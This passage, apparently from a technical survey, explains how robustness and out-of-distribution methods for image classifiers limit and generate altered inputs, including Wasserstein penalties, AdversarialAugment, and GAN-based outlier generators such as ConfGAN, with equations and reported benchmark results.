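Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, replace pixel distance with an estimate of how different two images look to a person. They use the LPIPS distance, which compares the activations that two images produce inside a neural network:

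$$d(x,x')=\lVert a(x)-a(x')\rVert_2\le\varepsilon$$

where a(x) is the list of activations from several layers, after normalisation. Shifting the stripes by one pixel should change these activations much less than it changes the pixels. The aim is to approximate the set of all changes that fool a model but that people cannot see.

This protects well against attacks on pixels. In a comparison on CIFAR-10 by Calian and colleagues, the best classifier trained this way got 28.7% of images right under an attack with a limit of 8/255 per value. A different classifier trained this way did best on common corruptions, but its average error of 23.5% was little better than an ordinary network's 25.8%, and its error in fog was 33.5%, compared with the ordinary network's 10.5%. A likely reason is that a limit meant to exclude visible changes also excludes fog and most other weather, even though a stop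 sign in fog is still a stop sign. Requiring a change to be invisible is therefore stricter than requiring it to preserve the label, and OOD inputs need only preserve the label.

### A limit on the average distance

A norm or LPIPS limit applies to each image separately. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, instead limit how far the adversary may move the whole distribution of inputs, using the Wasserstein distance:

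$$W_c(P,P_0)=\inf_{M}\ \mathbb{E}_{(z,z_0)\sim M}\big[c(z,z_0)\big]$$

Here P₀ is the training distribution, P is the adversary's distribution, and M is a way of pairing inputs from one with inputs from the other. The function c measures how far z is from z₀, usually as the squared distance, and "inf" means that we use the pairing with the smallest average c. Suppose there are ten signs and the average c may be at most 1. The adversary can change every sign by c = 1, or change one sign by c = 10 and leave the other nine alone, so it can concentrate on the inputs where the model is weakest.

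Finding the worst distribution within a fixed distance ρ is intractable for a deep network. Sinha and colleagues therefore drop the fixed limit and charge the adversary a price γ per unit of distance:

$$\max_P\big\{\mathbb{E}_P[L(\theta;z)]-\gamma W_c(P,P_0)\big\}=\mathbb{E}_{z_0\sim P_0}\Big[\max_z\big\{L(\theta;z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\big\}\Big]$$

The right-hand side needs only a separate search for each training input, which is much easier than a search over distributions.

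The penalty weight is hard to translate into a distance. Suppose that moving an input a distance d raises the loss by d + ½d² and incurs a penalty of ½d², multiplied by the weight. With a weight of 2, the loss minus the weighted penalty is largest at a distance of 1. With a weight of 1.1, it is largest at a distance of 10, and with a weight of 1 or less, it keeps growing with distance. A small reduction in the weight can therefore remove the limit altogether, and the weight at which this happens depends on how sharply the model's loss curves.

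If γ, the penalty on distance from the training data, is larger than the maximum curvature of the loss, the search for each input has only one peak, so the adversary can't get stuck in a local optimum as noise generators can. But a high penalty also keeps the inputs close to the training data, so Sinha and colleagues claim guarantees only for small to moderate robustness. They also need networks with smooth activation functions. For the popular ReLU function, which has a kink because it sets negative numbers to zero, they show that finding the worst input is NP-hard.

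The method gives an upper bound on the average loss over any distribution within distance ρ of the training set. The bound is γρ plus the average penalised loss, so it is 0.7 when γ = 2, ρ = 0.1 and the average penalised loss is 0.5. A trained generator gives only a lower bound on the largest average loss over these distributions. Training with the method takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training.

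### Moving the ruler inside the classifier

In pixel space, turning a grey digit red is a large change. Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, wanted to make such changes cheap, so they kept the Wasserstein penalty but measured distance between features, the outputs of the classifier's last hidden layer:

$$c_\theta\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=\tfrac12\lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert_2^2+\infty\cdot\mathbf{1}\{y\ne y'\}$$

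where h(x) is the list of features. The infinite term forbids the adversary to change the label attached to an image. It doesn't stop the image itself from changing until the label no longer fits.

Training alternates between updating the classifier and altering images. For digits, the program trains the classifier for 100 steps, then takes 15 gradient steps on each image to increase the loss minus the penalty, and adds the altered images to the training set. In later rounds, the program measures distance from the previous round's images, so an image can drift further from the original than any single round would allow.

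Volpi and colleagues trained on 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and tested on four other digit collections. Training with the feature distance worked better than training with the pixel distance. For every value of γ they tried, accuracy rose on house numbers, digits over coloured backgrounds and computer-generated digits. It fell on USPS, a set of handwritten digits that closely resembles MNIST, so training for distant inputs can reduce accuracy on nearby ones.

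Penalizing feature distance conflicts with raising the loss, because the classifier computes its loss from these same features. An image can raise the loss only if its features move, and the penalty grows as they do. *Out-of-Domain Generalization from a Single Source* (2021) argues that the constraint severely limits how far the new samples can get from the originals. It uses a Wasserstein autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild images, to relax the constraint and encourage larger moves.

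The right γ depends on how different future inputs will be from the training data, which the designer doesn't know. Volpi and colleagues trained a model for each of seven values, from 1 down to 0.000001, and for each test image used whichever model had the highest softmax confidence. This improved accuracy on most of the digit collections. Softmax confidence is still an odd basis for choosing a model, because high confidence on an unfamiliar input is one of the problems OOD testing is supposed to find.

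Another method also works inside the classifier but limits a narrower kind of change. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Encoding Robustness to Image Style via Adversarial Feature Perturbations*, start from the observation that the mean and spread of each feature channel carry much of an image's style, such as its colours and textures. (A channel is a grid of numbers that records where in the image one learned pattern occurs.) Their module, AdvBN, changes only these two statistics:

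$$f'=\delta_\sigma\,(f-\mu(f))+\delta_\mu\,\mu(f),\qquad |\delta_\mu-1|\le\varepsilon,\quad |\delta_\sigma-1|\le\varepsilon$$

where f is a channel's values, μ(f) is their mean, and the adversary picks the two multipliers for each channel. If a channel has the values 1, 2 and 3, then δσ = 0.5 and δμ = 1.5 give 2.5, 3 and 3.5. The order of the values stays the same, so the channel still shows where its pattern is strongest.

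Shu and colleagues used a much looser bound than the one in this example. They fixed the step size at 0.2, searched for the best number of steps and chose six, with ε = 6 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. The multipliers can therefore range from −0.1 to 2.1. If the multiplier for the spread is zero, all of a channel's values become equal, which erases its content along with its style.

The altered features are not images, so the researchers trained a decoder to turn features back into pictures that people could inspect. Some of the pictures had unnatural colours, and in one a zebra had lost its stripes. A zebra without stripes looks a lot like a horse, so this change of style may have removed what the label depended on.

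Training on these features still helped. Papers often report ImageNet-C results as a mean corruption error, which averages a model's error on each corruption as a percentage of the error of AlexNet, an older network. AdvBN lowered this figure from 76.7 to 72.7. It also raised accuracy from 7.4% to 11.9% on ImageNet photographs repainted in the style of random paintings. In the fairest comparison, the versions with and without AdvBN both started from the image edits of the AutoAugment method and received the same amount of extra training, and AdvBN lowered the mean corruption error from 72.1 to 68.6.

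### Limits learned from examples of real change

None of the limits so far uses examples of the changes that a model will meet. If a camera has photographed the same road in sun and in snow, a program can learn from the pairs what snow does. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, train a generator g on such pairs and define the budget by its inputs:

$$S(x)=\{\,g(z,x):\ \lVert z\rVert_2\le\varepsilon\,\}$$

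The list z describes a change, and g applies that change to the image x. If the training pairs contain snow but no black squares, limiting z instead of the pixels lets the generator cover a whole photograph with snow but keeps it from painting a black square.

The generator is part of a conditional variational autoencoder. During training, an encoder network receives both images of a pair and outputs a distribution over z. The generator receives the original image and a z sampled from this distribution, and is trained to reconstruct the changed image. A penalty keeps the encoder's distribution close to one that a third network computes from the original image alone. Sampling z from the third network's distribution should therefore produce plausible changes to unpaired images.

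Wong and Kolter propose two tests of a learned set. One asks whether the set contains a close match for each real changed image x̃, meaning that

$$\min_{\lVert z\rVert\le\varepsilon} d\big(g(z,x),\tilde x\big)<\delta$$

for a small δ. A set of all possible images would pass easily, so this test can't detect a budget that is too large. The other asks whether a random draw from the set is reasonably likely to give something like the real changed image, which a set full of irrelevant images would fail. They prove that a sufficiently well-trained autoencoder of this type satisfies both, though they note that in practice such networks may not reach the theoretical limits.

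To choose ε, they encode the real pairs and check how large z has to be. For blur, weather and digital corruptions of CIFAR-10 images, half of the encodings lie within a radius of 3.9 and three quarters within 10.2. This makes a radius of 3.9 easier to interpret than a pixel norm of 135.

The learned set improved accuracy even on corruptions missing from the training pairs. The pairs covered 12 corruptions, and three others were held out. Accuracy on the held-out corruptions was 68.1% with ordinary training, 85.0% with training directly on the corrupted images, 89.6% with training on random samples from the learned set, and 89.9% with adversarial training within the set. As with noise, most of the benefit came from choosing good changes and little from the adversary. The results were less favourable in another experiment, where models labelled materials in photographs of rooms under 25 kinds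 of lighting. Accuracy in changed lighting was 45.2% with training directly on the real photographs and 41.7% with adversarial training on the learned set. The adversarially trained model was better only under the worst lighting that the generator could produce.

Pairs are hard to collect, since the same car rarely passes the same sign twice in different weather. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, can learn from two unpaired collections, such as fair-weather photographs and snowy ones. A translation network G learns to turn images from one collection into images that would fit in the other, and the classifier then trains against the worst setting of G:

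$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L\big(f_\theta(G(x,\delta)),y\big)\Big]$$

where δ controls the kind and strength of the change and Δ is its permitted range. An engineer can also reuse a learned G on a new dataset, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey's thesis, includes experiments of this kind.

*Model-Based Domain Generalization* (2021) extends the idea to data from several sources, or domains, for example tissue images from different hospitals. It requires the classifier to give the same answer before and after a translation from one domain to another:

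$$f_\theta(x)=f_\theta(G(x,e))\quad\text{for every domain } e$$

An algorithm enforces this by raising the penalty for as long as violations persist. The translations come from the training domains, so the method assumes that a new hospital will differ from the old ones in the same ways the old ones differ from each other. Training on unpaired data also risks unwanted changes. If the snowy photographs came mostly from motorways, where speed limits are higher, the translation network could learn to change a 30 sign to an 80 when it adds snow.

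### AdversarialAugment

AdversarialAugment, the method of Calian and colleagues, needs no examples of changed images. It starts from an image-to-image network that someone has already trained for another purpose, such as sharpening or compressing pictures. Small changes to that network's weights make it reproduce an image imperfectly, for example with shifted colours or some blur. The budget limits the changes to the weights:

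$$\mathcal{C}(x)=\Big\{c_{\phi+\delta}(x):\ \max_i\frac{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_2}{\lVert\phi_i\rVert_2}\le\nu\Big\}$$

where c is the image-to-image network, φᵢ are the weights of its layer i and δᵢ are the changes to them. With ν = 0.015, a layer whose weights have a norm of 10 may change by at most 0.15. Setting every δᵢ to −φᵢ would erase the network and could turn every image black, but that is a relative change of 1, about 67 times the limit.

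For each training image, the program starts from a small random change to the weights, runs the image through the network and computes the classifier's loss on the result. It then adjusts the weights to raise that loss and scales back any layer that has gone over the limit. After 10 such steps for CIFAR-10, or 3 for ImageNet, the classifier trains on the final image. The program repeats this search for every image, so the method is a per-input attack that works through a generator's weights. The search also takes a lot of compute. One of the networks, EDSR, has about 1.4 million weights to adjust, compared with 983 in the noise generator.

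A limit on the weights doesn't directly limit the damage to the image, so Calian and colleagues chose the radius ν by measuring the structural similarity (SSIM) between original and altered images. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows and equals 1 for identical images. With EDSR and a radius of 0.0075, most scores were around 0.99, so the altered images were nearly copies. At 0.015, the scores varied more but their average was still high, and the researchers judged that this radius gave enough variety without destroying the content.

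Some images still came out badly damaged, so they added a safeguard. If an altered image x̂ is too dissimilar from the original x, the program blends the two:

$$x_s=(1-s)\,x+s\,\hat x$$

The method tries nine values of s between 0 and 1, fits a quadratic curve to the dissimilarities and picks the largest s for which the curve is within the threshold. If the dissimilarity grows as 0.5s², reaching 0.5 at the full change, the CIFAR-10 threshold of 0.3 gives an s of about 0.77. The classifier then gets a blend of roughly three quarters altered image and one quarter original. The ImageNet threshold is 0.7, which allows much heavier damage.

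In combination with two other augmentation methods, AdversarialAugment reached a mean corruption error of 7.83% on CIFAR-10-C, where the measure is simply the average error over all corruptions. Calian and colleagues compare this with 8.11% for DeepAugment and 10.90% for AugMix, and it was the best result at the time. DeepAugment also distorts the weights of image-to-image networks, including EDSR, but with random operations written by hand and no adversary. The researchers' own runs, all with the same type of network, show more clearly what the adversary contributed:

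| Other augmentation | Error without AdversarialAugment | Error with AdversarialAugment (EDSR) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.37% | 15.47% |
| AugMix | 12.26% | 9.40% |
| DeepAugment | 11.94% | 12.37% |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 7.99% | 7.83% |

The adversary alone nearly halves the error, but either random method alone does better. Adding the adversary to both random methods lowers the error by only 0.16 points, less than the variation between nearby radii. With all three methods, the error was 7.99% at a radius of 0.0075, 8.41% at 0.01125, 7.83% at 0.015 and 8.10% at 0.0225. There is no clear trend, so the advantage in the last row may well be chance. Siedel and colleagues' 2025 result, obtained without an adversary, corresponds to an error of 6.46%.

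When the program kept the random starting change and skipped the adversary's search, the error was 28.35%, hardly better than ordinary training. This is weak evidence that the search helps, because a small random change to over a million weights mostly cancels itself out. DeepAugment's hand-written distortions are a stronger baseline, and they gave an error of 11.94% without a search.

The results on ImageNet are better. Adding AdversarialAugment with four image-to-image networks to the two random methods lowered the mean corruption error, scaled by AlexNet's error, from 70.05 to 62.90. Almost all of the gain came from digital corruptions such as pixelation and JPEG compression, where the unscaled error fell from 59.1% to 44.3%. Error on weather corruptions stayed at about 45%. This fits the choice of generators, since networks built to compress, sharpen and fill in pictures probably fail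 in ways that resemble digital artefacts more than snow. Accuracy on clean photographs fell from 71.6% to 69.3%.

Calian and colleagues also checked which corruptions the generators can imitate. They adjusted the weights of EDSR and of a compression network to turn clean CIFAR-10 images into their corrupted versions. The networks reproduced most corruptions well, with average similarities of 0.91 and 0.84, but not brightness or snow. This test only mildly penalised large weight changes and did not enforce the radius of 0.015, so the generators may be able to imitate fewer corruptions within that radius.

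The same radius also has very different effects on different networks. With the compression network, a radius of 0.015 blurred the small CIFAR-10 images so badly that the classifier's accuracy on clean images fell from 91.2% to 75.2%. An engineer who switches to a new generator therefore has to choose the radius again by looking at its output.

### Who sets the limit

Every budget rests on an assumption about which changes are harmless, and someone has to choose its size:

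| Limit on | Main assumption | How the designers set it |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel norm (Adversarial Noise Training) | Noise of this size leaves the object recognisable | Matched to the random noise that scored best on the benchmark |
| Perceptual distance | Network activations reflect what people notice | A maximum distance chosen before training |
| Average distance, in pixels or features | Nearby inputs share a label | A price γ, or several with a rule for picking a model |
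| Feature means and spreads | These carry style and not content | A search over the number of attack steps |
| Input to a generator trained on pairs | Future changes resemble the collected pairs | Percentiles of real changes |
| Translation between domains | New domains differ as the old ones do | The choice of domains, plus a range for δ |
| Weights of an image-to-image network | Small weight changes do little damage | Inspection of similarity scores |

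Later methods also limit the generator with a discriminator or, for agents, with regret. None of these limits directly measures whether an image's label is still correct, so people have to check.

If designers use a benchmark to tune the generator's limit, the benchmark becomes a weaker test of unfamiliar inputs, because it has helped determine how unfamiliar the generated inputs are. A limit based on collected examples avoids this problem only if the examples are independent of the test. Wong and Kolter's training pairs included most of the corruption types in their tests, so they held out three types.

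Testing at a single radius can also understate how much the adversary contributes. Within the set they learned from corrupted images, Wong and Kolter compared adversarial training with training on random samples, using attacks at three radii. At a radius of 2.7, accuracy was 72.1% with adversarial training and 68.6% with random samples. At 3.9, it was 66.1% and 63.3%, and at 10.2, it was 55.6% and 43.4%. The adversary's advantage was therefore about 3 points at the two smaller radii and 12 at the largest.

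## How does a generator produce inputs that a model should refuse to classify?

The generators in the last two sections alter images in ways that should leave their correct labels unchanged. A generator of images with no correct label, such as cats for a traffic-sign classifier, needs a different goal. Outliers just beyond the edge of the training data are harder to produce than random static but more useful, because a classifier that has learned to give static low confidence may still confidently label a cat as a stop sign. The generator must find these outliers without any examples of them.

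### Building the loss

Lee and colleagues start from the ordinary classification loss and add terms to it. The first addition should make the classifier unsure about outliers. It measures how far the classifier's probabilities p are from the uniform distribution U, which gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p)=\sum_{c=1}^{K}\frac{1}{K}\log\frac{1/K}{p_c}$$

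With two classes, the prediction (0.5, 0.5) has a divergence of 0. For (0.99, 0.01), the divergence is ½ ln(0.5/0.99) + ½ ln(0.5/0.01), or about 1.61 nats.

This term needs outliers, so a generator G supplies them by turning random numbers into images. If the classifier is already unsure about static, G could keep the divergence at zero by producing nothing else. The last addition is therefore the discriminator D of an ordinary GAN, which estimates the probability that an image comes from the training data. The complete objective is

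$$\min_G\max_D\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[-\log p_\theta(y|x)\big]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim G}\big[\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot|x))\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\big[\log D(x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim G}\big[\log(1-D(x))\big]$$

where β sets the weight of the divergence.

The classifier and the generator are both trained to lower the divergence, and only the discriminator is trained against the generator. Suppose a generated image gets the prediction (0.99, 0.01). The classifier's update changes its weights so that this image would get a more even prediction. The generator's update changes the image, moving it towards one that already gets a more even prediction. The discriminator's terms pull the images towards the training data, where the classifier is confident, and the divergence pushes them towards places where it is unsure. If β is set correctly, the images end up at the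 edge of the data.

Because the generator cooperates with the classifier by lowering the divergence, it moves away from the images on which the classifier is most wrongly confident. The classifier learns nothing from an image with a perfectly even prediction, because the divergence is zero.

An even prediction is also an unreliable sign that an image is an outlier. Lee and colleagues use the exponential of the divergence as a rough measure of how common an image is in the training data. By that measure, an image with the prediction (0.99, 0.01) is about five times as common as one with (0.5, 0.5). But a scratched sign that could be a 30 or an 80 also gets (0.5, 0.5), however common such signs are. In an experiment with handwritten digits, the generator produced some new images that looked like digits.

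### Does the training have to converge?

The discriminator's step in the alternating algorithm raises the objective. This invalidates Lee and colleagues' argument that the algorithm must converge because it steadily lowers the objective.

Suppose, for example, that the classifier already gives even predictions on all generated images, so that only the discriminator's two terms can change. If D outputs 0.5 for every image, the terms add up to 2 ln 0.5, or −1.39. After some training, D outputs 0.8 for real images and 0.2 for generated ones, and the sum rises to 2 ln 0.8, or −0.45. The generator then changes its images so that D outputs 0.8 for them too, and the sum falls to ln 0.8 + ln 0.2, or −1.83. When D adapts, the sum rises again. This can go on indefinitely, like the game with the product θφ in the section on noise generators. The claim would hold for the objective's value if the discriminator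 stayed fixed and the other two networks took small enough steps on the full data. When all three networks learn, training may settle down in practice, but it isn't guaranteed to.

### Why nearby outliers help

Lee and colleagues illustrate why outliers near the data are useful, using two clusters of points in a square that runs from −50 to 50 on each axis. They trained a small classifier on the clusters plus 100 outliers. When the outliers came from the whole square, the classifier remained overconfident in regions near the clusters. When they came from a smaller square, from −20 to 20, it was confident only on the clusters and unsure everywhere else, including the parts of the large square that contained no outliers.

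The large square has 6.25 times the area of the small one, so 100 points cover it much more thinly. In ten dimensions, the larger range would have about 9,500 times the volume of the smaller one. Even a small photograph has thousands of dimensions.

Joint training also helped on photographs. At the 95% setting, the CIFAR-10 classifier described earlier had rejected only 14.0% of the scenes in the LSUN collection. After joint training, it rejected 39.1%, and its AUROC rose from 0.41 to 0.75. It also rejected 35.0% of images from TinyImageNet, a varied set of small photographs, up from 13.6%. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 went from 80.1% to 81.4%. A classifier of SVHN house numbers improved far more, rejecting 98.9% of LSUN scenes after joint training, up from 46.3%.

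The researchers also ran a control without a generator, in which SVHN images of house numbers served as the outliers for the CIFAR-10 classifier. The classifier learned to reject little besides house numbers. It rejected 99.8% of SVHN test images but only 9.9% of TinyImageNet and 10.5% of LSUN, slightly less than with ordinary training. In the reverse experiment, with CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers, the house-number classifier rejected at least 99.9% of every outlier collection in the test, probably because photographs of animals and vehicles vary much more than house numbers do.

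Variety matters for generated outliers too. In one experiment, Lee and colleagues penalized similarity between the generated images. Rejection of LSUN scenes rose from 39.1% to 49.1%, but rejection of SVHN images fell from 25.4% to 13.2%.

All these figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers tuned β and other settings on 1,000 images from each outlier collection, and they report the best test result for each method. The generator never trained on LSUN, but the choice of settings depended on it.

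### A generator that looks for misplaced confidence

Sricharan and Srivastava (2018), in *Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples*, reverse the generator's goal. Their method, ConfGAN, looks for inputs about which the classifier is wrongly confident. The objective is almost the same, except that the generator raises it:

$$\min_\theta\max_G\max_D\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[-\log p_\theta(y|x)\big]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim G}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,U)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\big[\log D(x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim G}\big[\log(1-D(x))\big]$$

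One sentence in the paper has the classifier aim for low entropy on the generated images, but the equation has it minimise the divergence from uniform, which means high entropy. The change of sign reverses the generator's alliances:

| Part of the loss | Generator of Lee and colleagues | Generator of Sricharan and Srivastava |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence from uniform | Lowers it, as the classifier does | Raises it, against the classifier |
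| Discriminator's terms | Lowers them, against the discriminator | Raises them, as the discriminator does |

Given an image with the prediction (0.99, 0.01), ConfGAN's generator is trained to push the prediction further towards (1, 0), while the classifier is trained to bring it back to (0.5, 0.5).

The formula also swaps the order of p and U in the divergence. The swapped version can't exceed log K, which is 0.69 for two classes, and equals 0.64 for the prediction (0.99, 0.01). The original version has no upper limit, so a generator that maximised it could increase it without limit through a single extreme prediction. Sricharan and Srivastava keep the original order for the classifier's update because its gradients are stronger. At (0.99, 0.01), the gradient with respect to the gap between the two logits is 0.49 for the original and 0.045 for the swapped version.

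Nothing in ConfGAN's objective keeps the generated images near the training data. The objective rewards the generator when the discriminator recognises its images as fake, which pushes them away from the data. This push weakens once the images are obviously fake, but the confidence term still rewards any image that the classifier labels confidently, however far it is from the data. The only other limits on the images are the range of pixel values, the generator's design and the classifier's own training, which keeps lowering confidence on whatever the generator produces. These limits seem to have been enough to keep the images close to the data in an experiment with handwritten characters, where they looked like clear but incomplete pieces of characters.

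The character classifier trained with ConfGAN detected outliers nearly as well as one trained on the actual test outliers, which were pictures of clothing. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, ConfGAN beat the method of Lee and colleagues on all three outlier collections, improving AUROC by about 12% on average.

ConfGAN is also the better starting point for testing a finished classifier. If an engineer freezes the classifier and trains only the generator, ConfGAN's objective leads the generator to inputs that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence, whereas the objective of Lee and colleagues would lead it to images on which the classifier already has low confidence.

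### The generated outliers leave gaps

Both methods assume that outliers near the data will make the classifier unsure about everything further out. *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, 2019) tested this in two dimensions, with clusters of points centred at (−10, 0) and (10, 0).

Vernekar and colleagues first tested whether the generator surrounds the data. A figure from Lee and colleagues shows generated points all around two clusters, but the classifier had already trained on outliers from a square around the clusters, so it could guide the generator to the right places. Without that earlier training, and after much tuning, Vernekar and colleagues got points that lay close to the clusters but covered only parts of their edge. They explain that the loss rewards points where the classifier is unsure but doesn't require the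 points to surround the clusters. A generator that fails to surround two round clusters on a plane is unlikely to surround photographs of ten kinds of object.

They then placed outliers around the clusters to see whether complete coverage would be enough. The classifier was still highly confident about many points further away, because ReLU makes each logit a piecewise linear function of the input. Along a straight line away from the data, every logit eventually rises or falls at a constant rate, and the one that rises fastest becomes the largest. Suppose two logits are equal at some point and then rise by 0.3 and 0.2 per unit of distance. After 10 units the gap is 1 and the confidence is 73%. After 50 units the gap is 5 and the confidence is 99.3%. Pixel values have a limited range, so the argument doesn't transfer directly to images, but Vernekar and colleagues also found confident regions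 at moderate distances.

They recommend an extra "reject" class for the outliers. If the logit of that class rises fastest in every direction, the farther away a point is, the more confidently the classifier labels it an outlier. This worked in their two-dimensional test, though they can't guarantee that training will lead to such a solution. When the outliers came from the whole square instead of the edge, the reject class and the divergence term worked equally well.

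How well a reject class works depends heavily on the outliers used to train it. Lee and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with a reject class, using SVHN images as the outliers. It rejected 99.6% of SVHN test images but 0.0% of the images from TinyImageNet and LSUN.

### Tying outliers to training examples

Later researchers tried to close the gaps by starting from a particular training image or class instead of from random numbers alone. The outliers should then be about as varied as the training data.

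Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation*, drop the adversary and use a conditional variational autoencoder. For handwritten digits, its encoder compresses each image into a list of 8 latent numbers, and its decoder turns such a list back into an image. The images that the decoder can produce form a thin surface, or manifold, in the space of all images. The method makes one kind of outlier by stepping off this surface:

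$$\tilde x=x+\beta v$$

Here v is a random unit vector perpendicular to the surface, and β is a random step length between 0.1 and 1. The other kind of input lies on the surface, at its edge. To generate these inputs, the program fits an ellipsoid around 95% of a class's latent vectors, picks points on the ellipsoid and decodes them. The classifier then learns to assign both kinds to a reject class.

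A digit classifier trained this way accepted 1.6% of handwritten letters, compared with 31.0% for the method of Lee and colleagues. A clothing classifier accepted 4.1% of digits, compared with 87.4%. But a classifier of the digits 0 to 4 accepted 23.0% of the digits 5 to 9, which served as outliers. This was slightly worse than the 21.9% for the earlier method and the 18.2% for plain softmax confidence.

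Some of these outliers probably should not be rejected. A step of length 1 changes each of a digit's 784 pixel values by only about 0.036 (as a root mean square), mostly in the background, so a 3 gains some faint grain behind it but is still a 3. Accuracy on clean digits stayed at about 99%, but the tests included no slightly noisy digits. Covering the edge is also hard, because with 784 pixel values and 8 latent numbers, 776 independent directions lead off the surface.

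Sensoy, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Classifiers using Generative Models*, let a trained generator choose how far to move each example. It takes a training image's latent list z and outputs the spread of the random noise ε to add. The decoder turns z + ε into an image x̄, and two discriminators judge the result. D′ judges latent lists and D judges images, and the generator maximises

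$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log D'(z+\varepsilon)+\log(1-D(\bar x))\big]$$

The first term keeps the noise small by rewarding latent lists that pass as real, and the second keeps it from vanishing by rewarding images that are clearly fake. As in ConfGAN, the generator and the image discriminator are trained towards the same goal, but here the other discriminator pulls the generator towards the data. The classifier plays no part in the generator's loss, so the generator cannot learn to target that classifier's particular mistakes.

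The classifier treats its outputs as amounts of evidence and adds 1 to each before converting them to probabilities. Evidence of 98 and 0 for two classes gives probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and no evidence for either gives 0.5 and 0.5. When trained on the first five CIFAR-10 classes and tested with the other five as outliers, this method had the highest AUROC of those compared, at 0.775. On handwritten digits split the same way, its AUROC of 0.965 was practically the same as the 0.966 for the method of Lee and colleagues.

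*UQGAN* (Oberdiek, Fink and Rottmann, 2022) trains a generator that takes a class label and surrounds each class separately with outliers. The generator works in the latent space of an autoencoder, and an extra penalty spreads the outliers in different directions. An outlier for one class may be a normal example of another, so the classifier has a separate yes-or-no output for each class. As in the original method, the classifier and the generator are both trained to raise the probability that the generated image lies outside its class.

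The separate outputs help distinguish the two sources of uncertainty. An image that fits two classes well has high entropy but still counts as familiar, while an image that fits no class counts as an outlier. This takes a single pass through one network, whereas subtracting entropies requires several models.

Oberdiek and colleagues also reran the earlier methods with the same classifier network. Each classifier in the table was trained on half of the classes, and the outliers were images from the other half and from several other collections. Dropout here means running the network repeatedly with randomly chosen units switched off and averaging the results.

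| AUROC | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.725 | 0.677 | 0.615 |
| Dropout alone | 0.776 | 0.678 | 0.634 |
| Lee and colleagues | 0.733 | 0.687 | 0.600 |
| Sensoy and colleagues | 0.860 | 0.774 | 0.847 |
| Oberdiek and colleagues | 0.865 | 0.801 | 0.793 |
| Oberdiek and colleagues, with dropout | 0.896 | 0.808 | 0.950 |

The original method was hardly better than softmax confidence. One likely reason is that these runs used its recommended settings without tuning them on the test outliers. Both methods that generate outliers in a latent space did much better on all three datasets. The evidence for surrounding each class separately is weaker. Without dropout, the class-by-class generator did about as well as the generator of Sensoy and colleagues on CIFAR-10, better on CIFAR-100 and worse on Tiny ImageNet.

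Amigo and Bui, in *Cascade Watchdog*, specify the distance directly. Their generator makes one outlier x̄ from each training image x and tries to keep two distances near a target t. One, d₁, is the distance between x̄ and x. The other, d₂, is the distance between x̄ and the copy of it that a fixed autoencoder produces, which tends to be large for images unlike the training data. The loss is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{2}\Big(|t-d_i|+\max(0,\,d_i-t)\Big)$$

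An outlier that is 0.1 too close adds 0.1 to the loss, and one that is 0.1 too far adds 0.2. In practice, the target controlled the distance only loosely. A target of 0.2 gave images with an autoencoder error of about 5.25, and targets of about 0.3 or more made the generator collapse.

A second detector then trains on the generated images to catch outliers that the autoencoder misses. When the training data were digits and the outliers were pictures of clothing, the autoencoder missed 653 outliers. The second detector caught 40% of these on average without rejecting any digits, or 77% while rejecting 3% of the digits. These results come from a single pair of easily distinguished datasets, so they are weak evidence about harder cases.

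### Changing the weights to change the outliers

A designer who already has some real outliers can put them straight into the divergence term, an approach called outlier exposure. But the control experiment with SVHN shows that the classifier may learn only about the outliers in its training set. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Implicit Outlier Transformation* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) uses an adversary to make the real outliers harder and more varied. The adversary does this by changing the classifier's weights, without a generator network.

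For a single layer, changing the weights can be the same as changing the input:

$$\big(W(I+\alpha A)\big)z=W\big((I+\alpha A)z\big)$$

On the left, the matrix A changes the weights W, while on the right it changes the layer's input z instead. Suppose the weights are (2, 1), the input is (1, 1) and A multiplies the first number by 1.5. The new weights (3, 1) give an output of 4 on the old input, and the old weights also give 4 on the new input (1.5, 1). Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, changes to all the layers correspond to a transformation of the original images.

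Their adversary looks for the weight change Q with the largest regret, meaning the gap between the classifier's loss and the lowest loss that any weights could achieve on the transformed outliers:

$$\max_{\lVert Q\rVert\le1}\Big[L(W+\alpha Q)-\min_{W'}L(W'+\alpha Q)\Big]$$

Here L is the average divergence from uniform on the real outliers. The classifier then learns to lower the loss under that change while still classifying normal images correctly. Regret is meant to keep training from focusing on outliers where the loss can't be lowered much. If the classifier's loss is 0.9 on one set of outliers and 0.6 on another, but the lowest possible losses are 0.8 and 0.1, the regrets are 0.1 and 0.5, so the second set has more room for improvement.

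In this setting, however, the lowest possible loss is always zero, because setting W′ = −αQ makes all the network's weights zero, and such a network gives an even prediction for every input. The regret in the formula therefore equals the plain loss.

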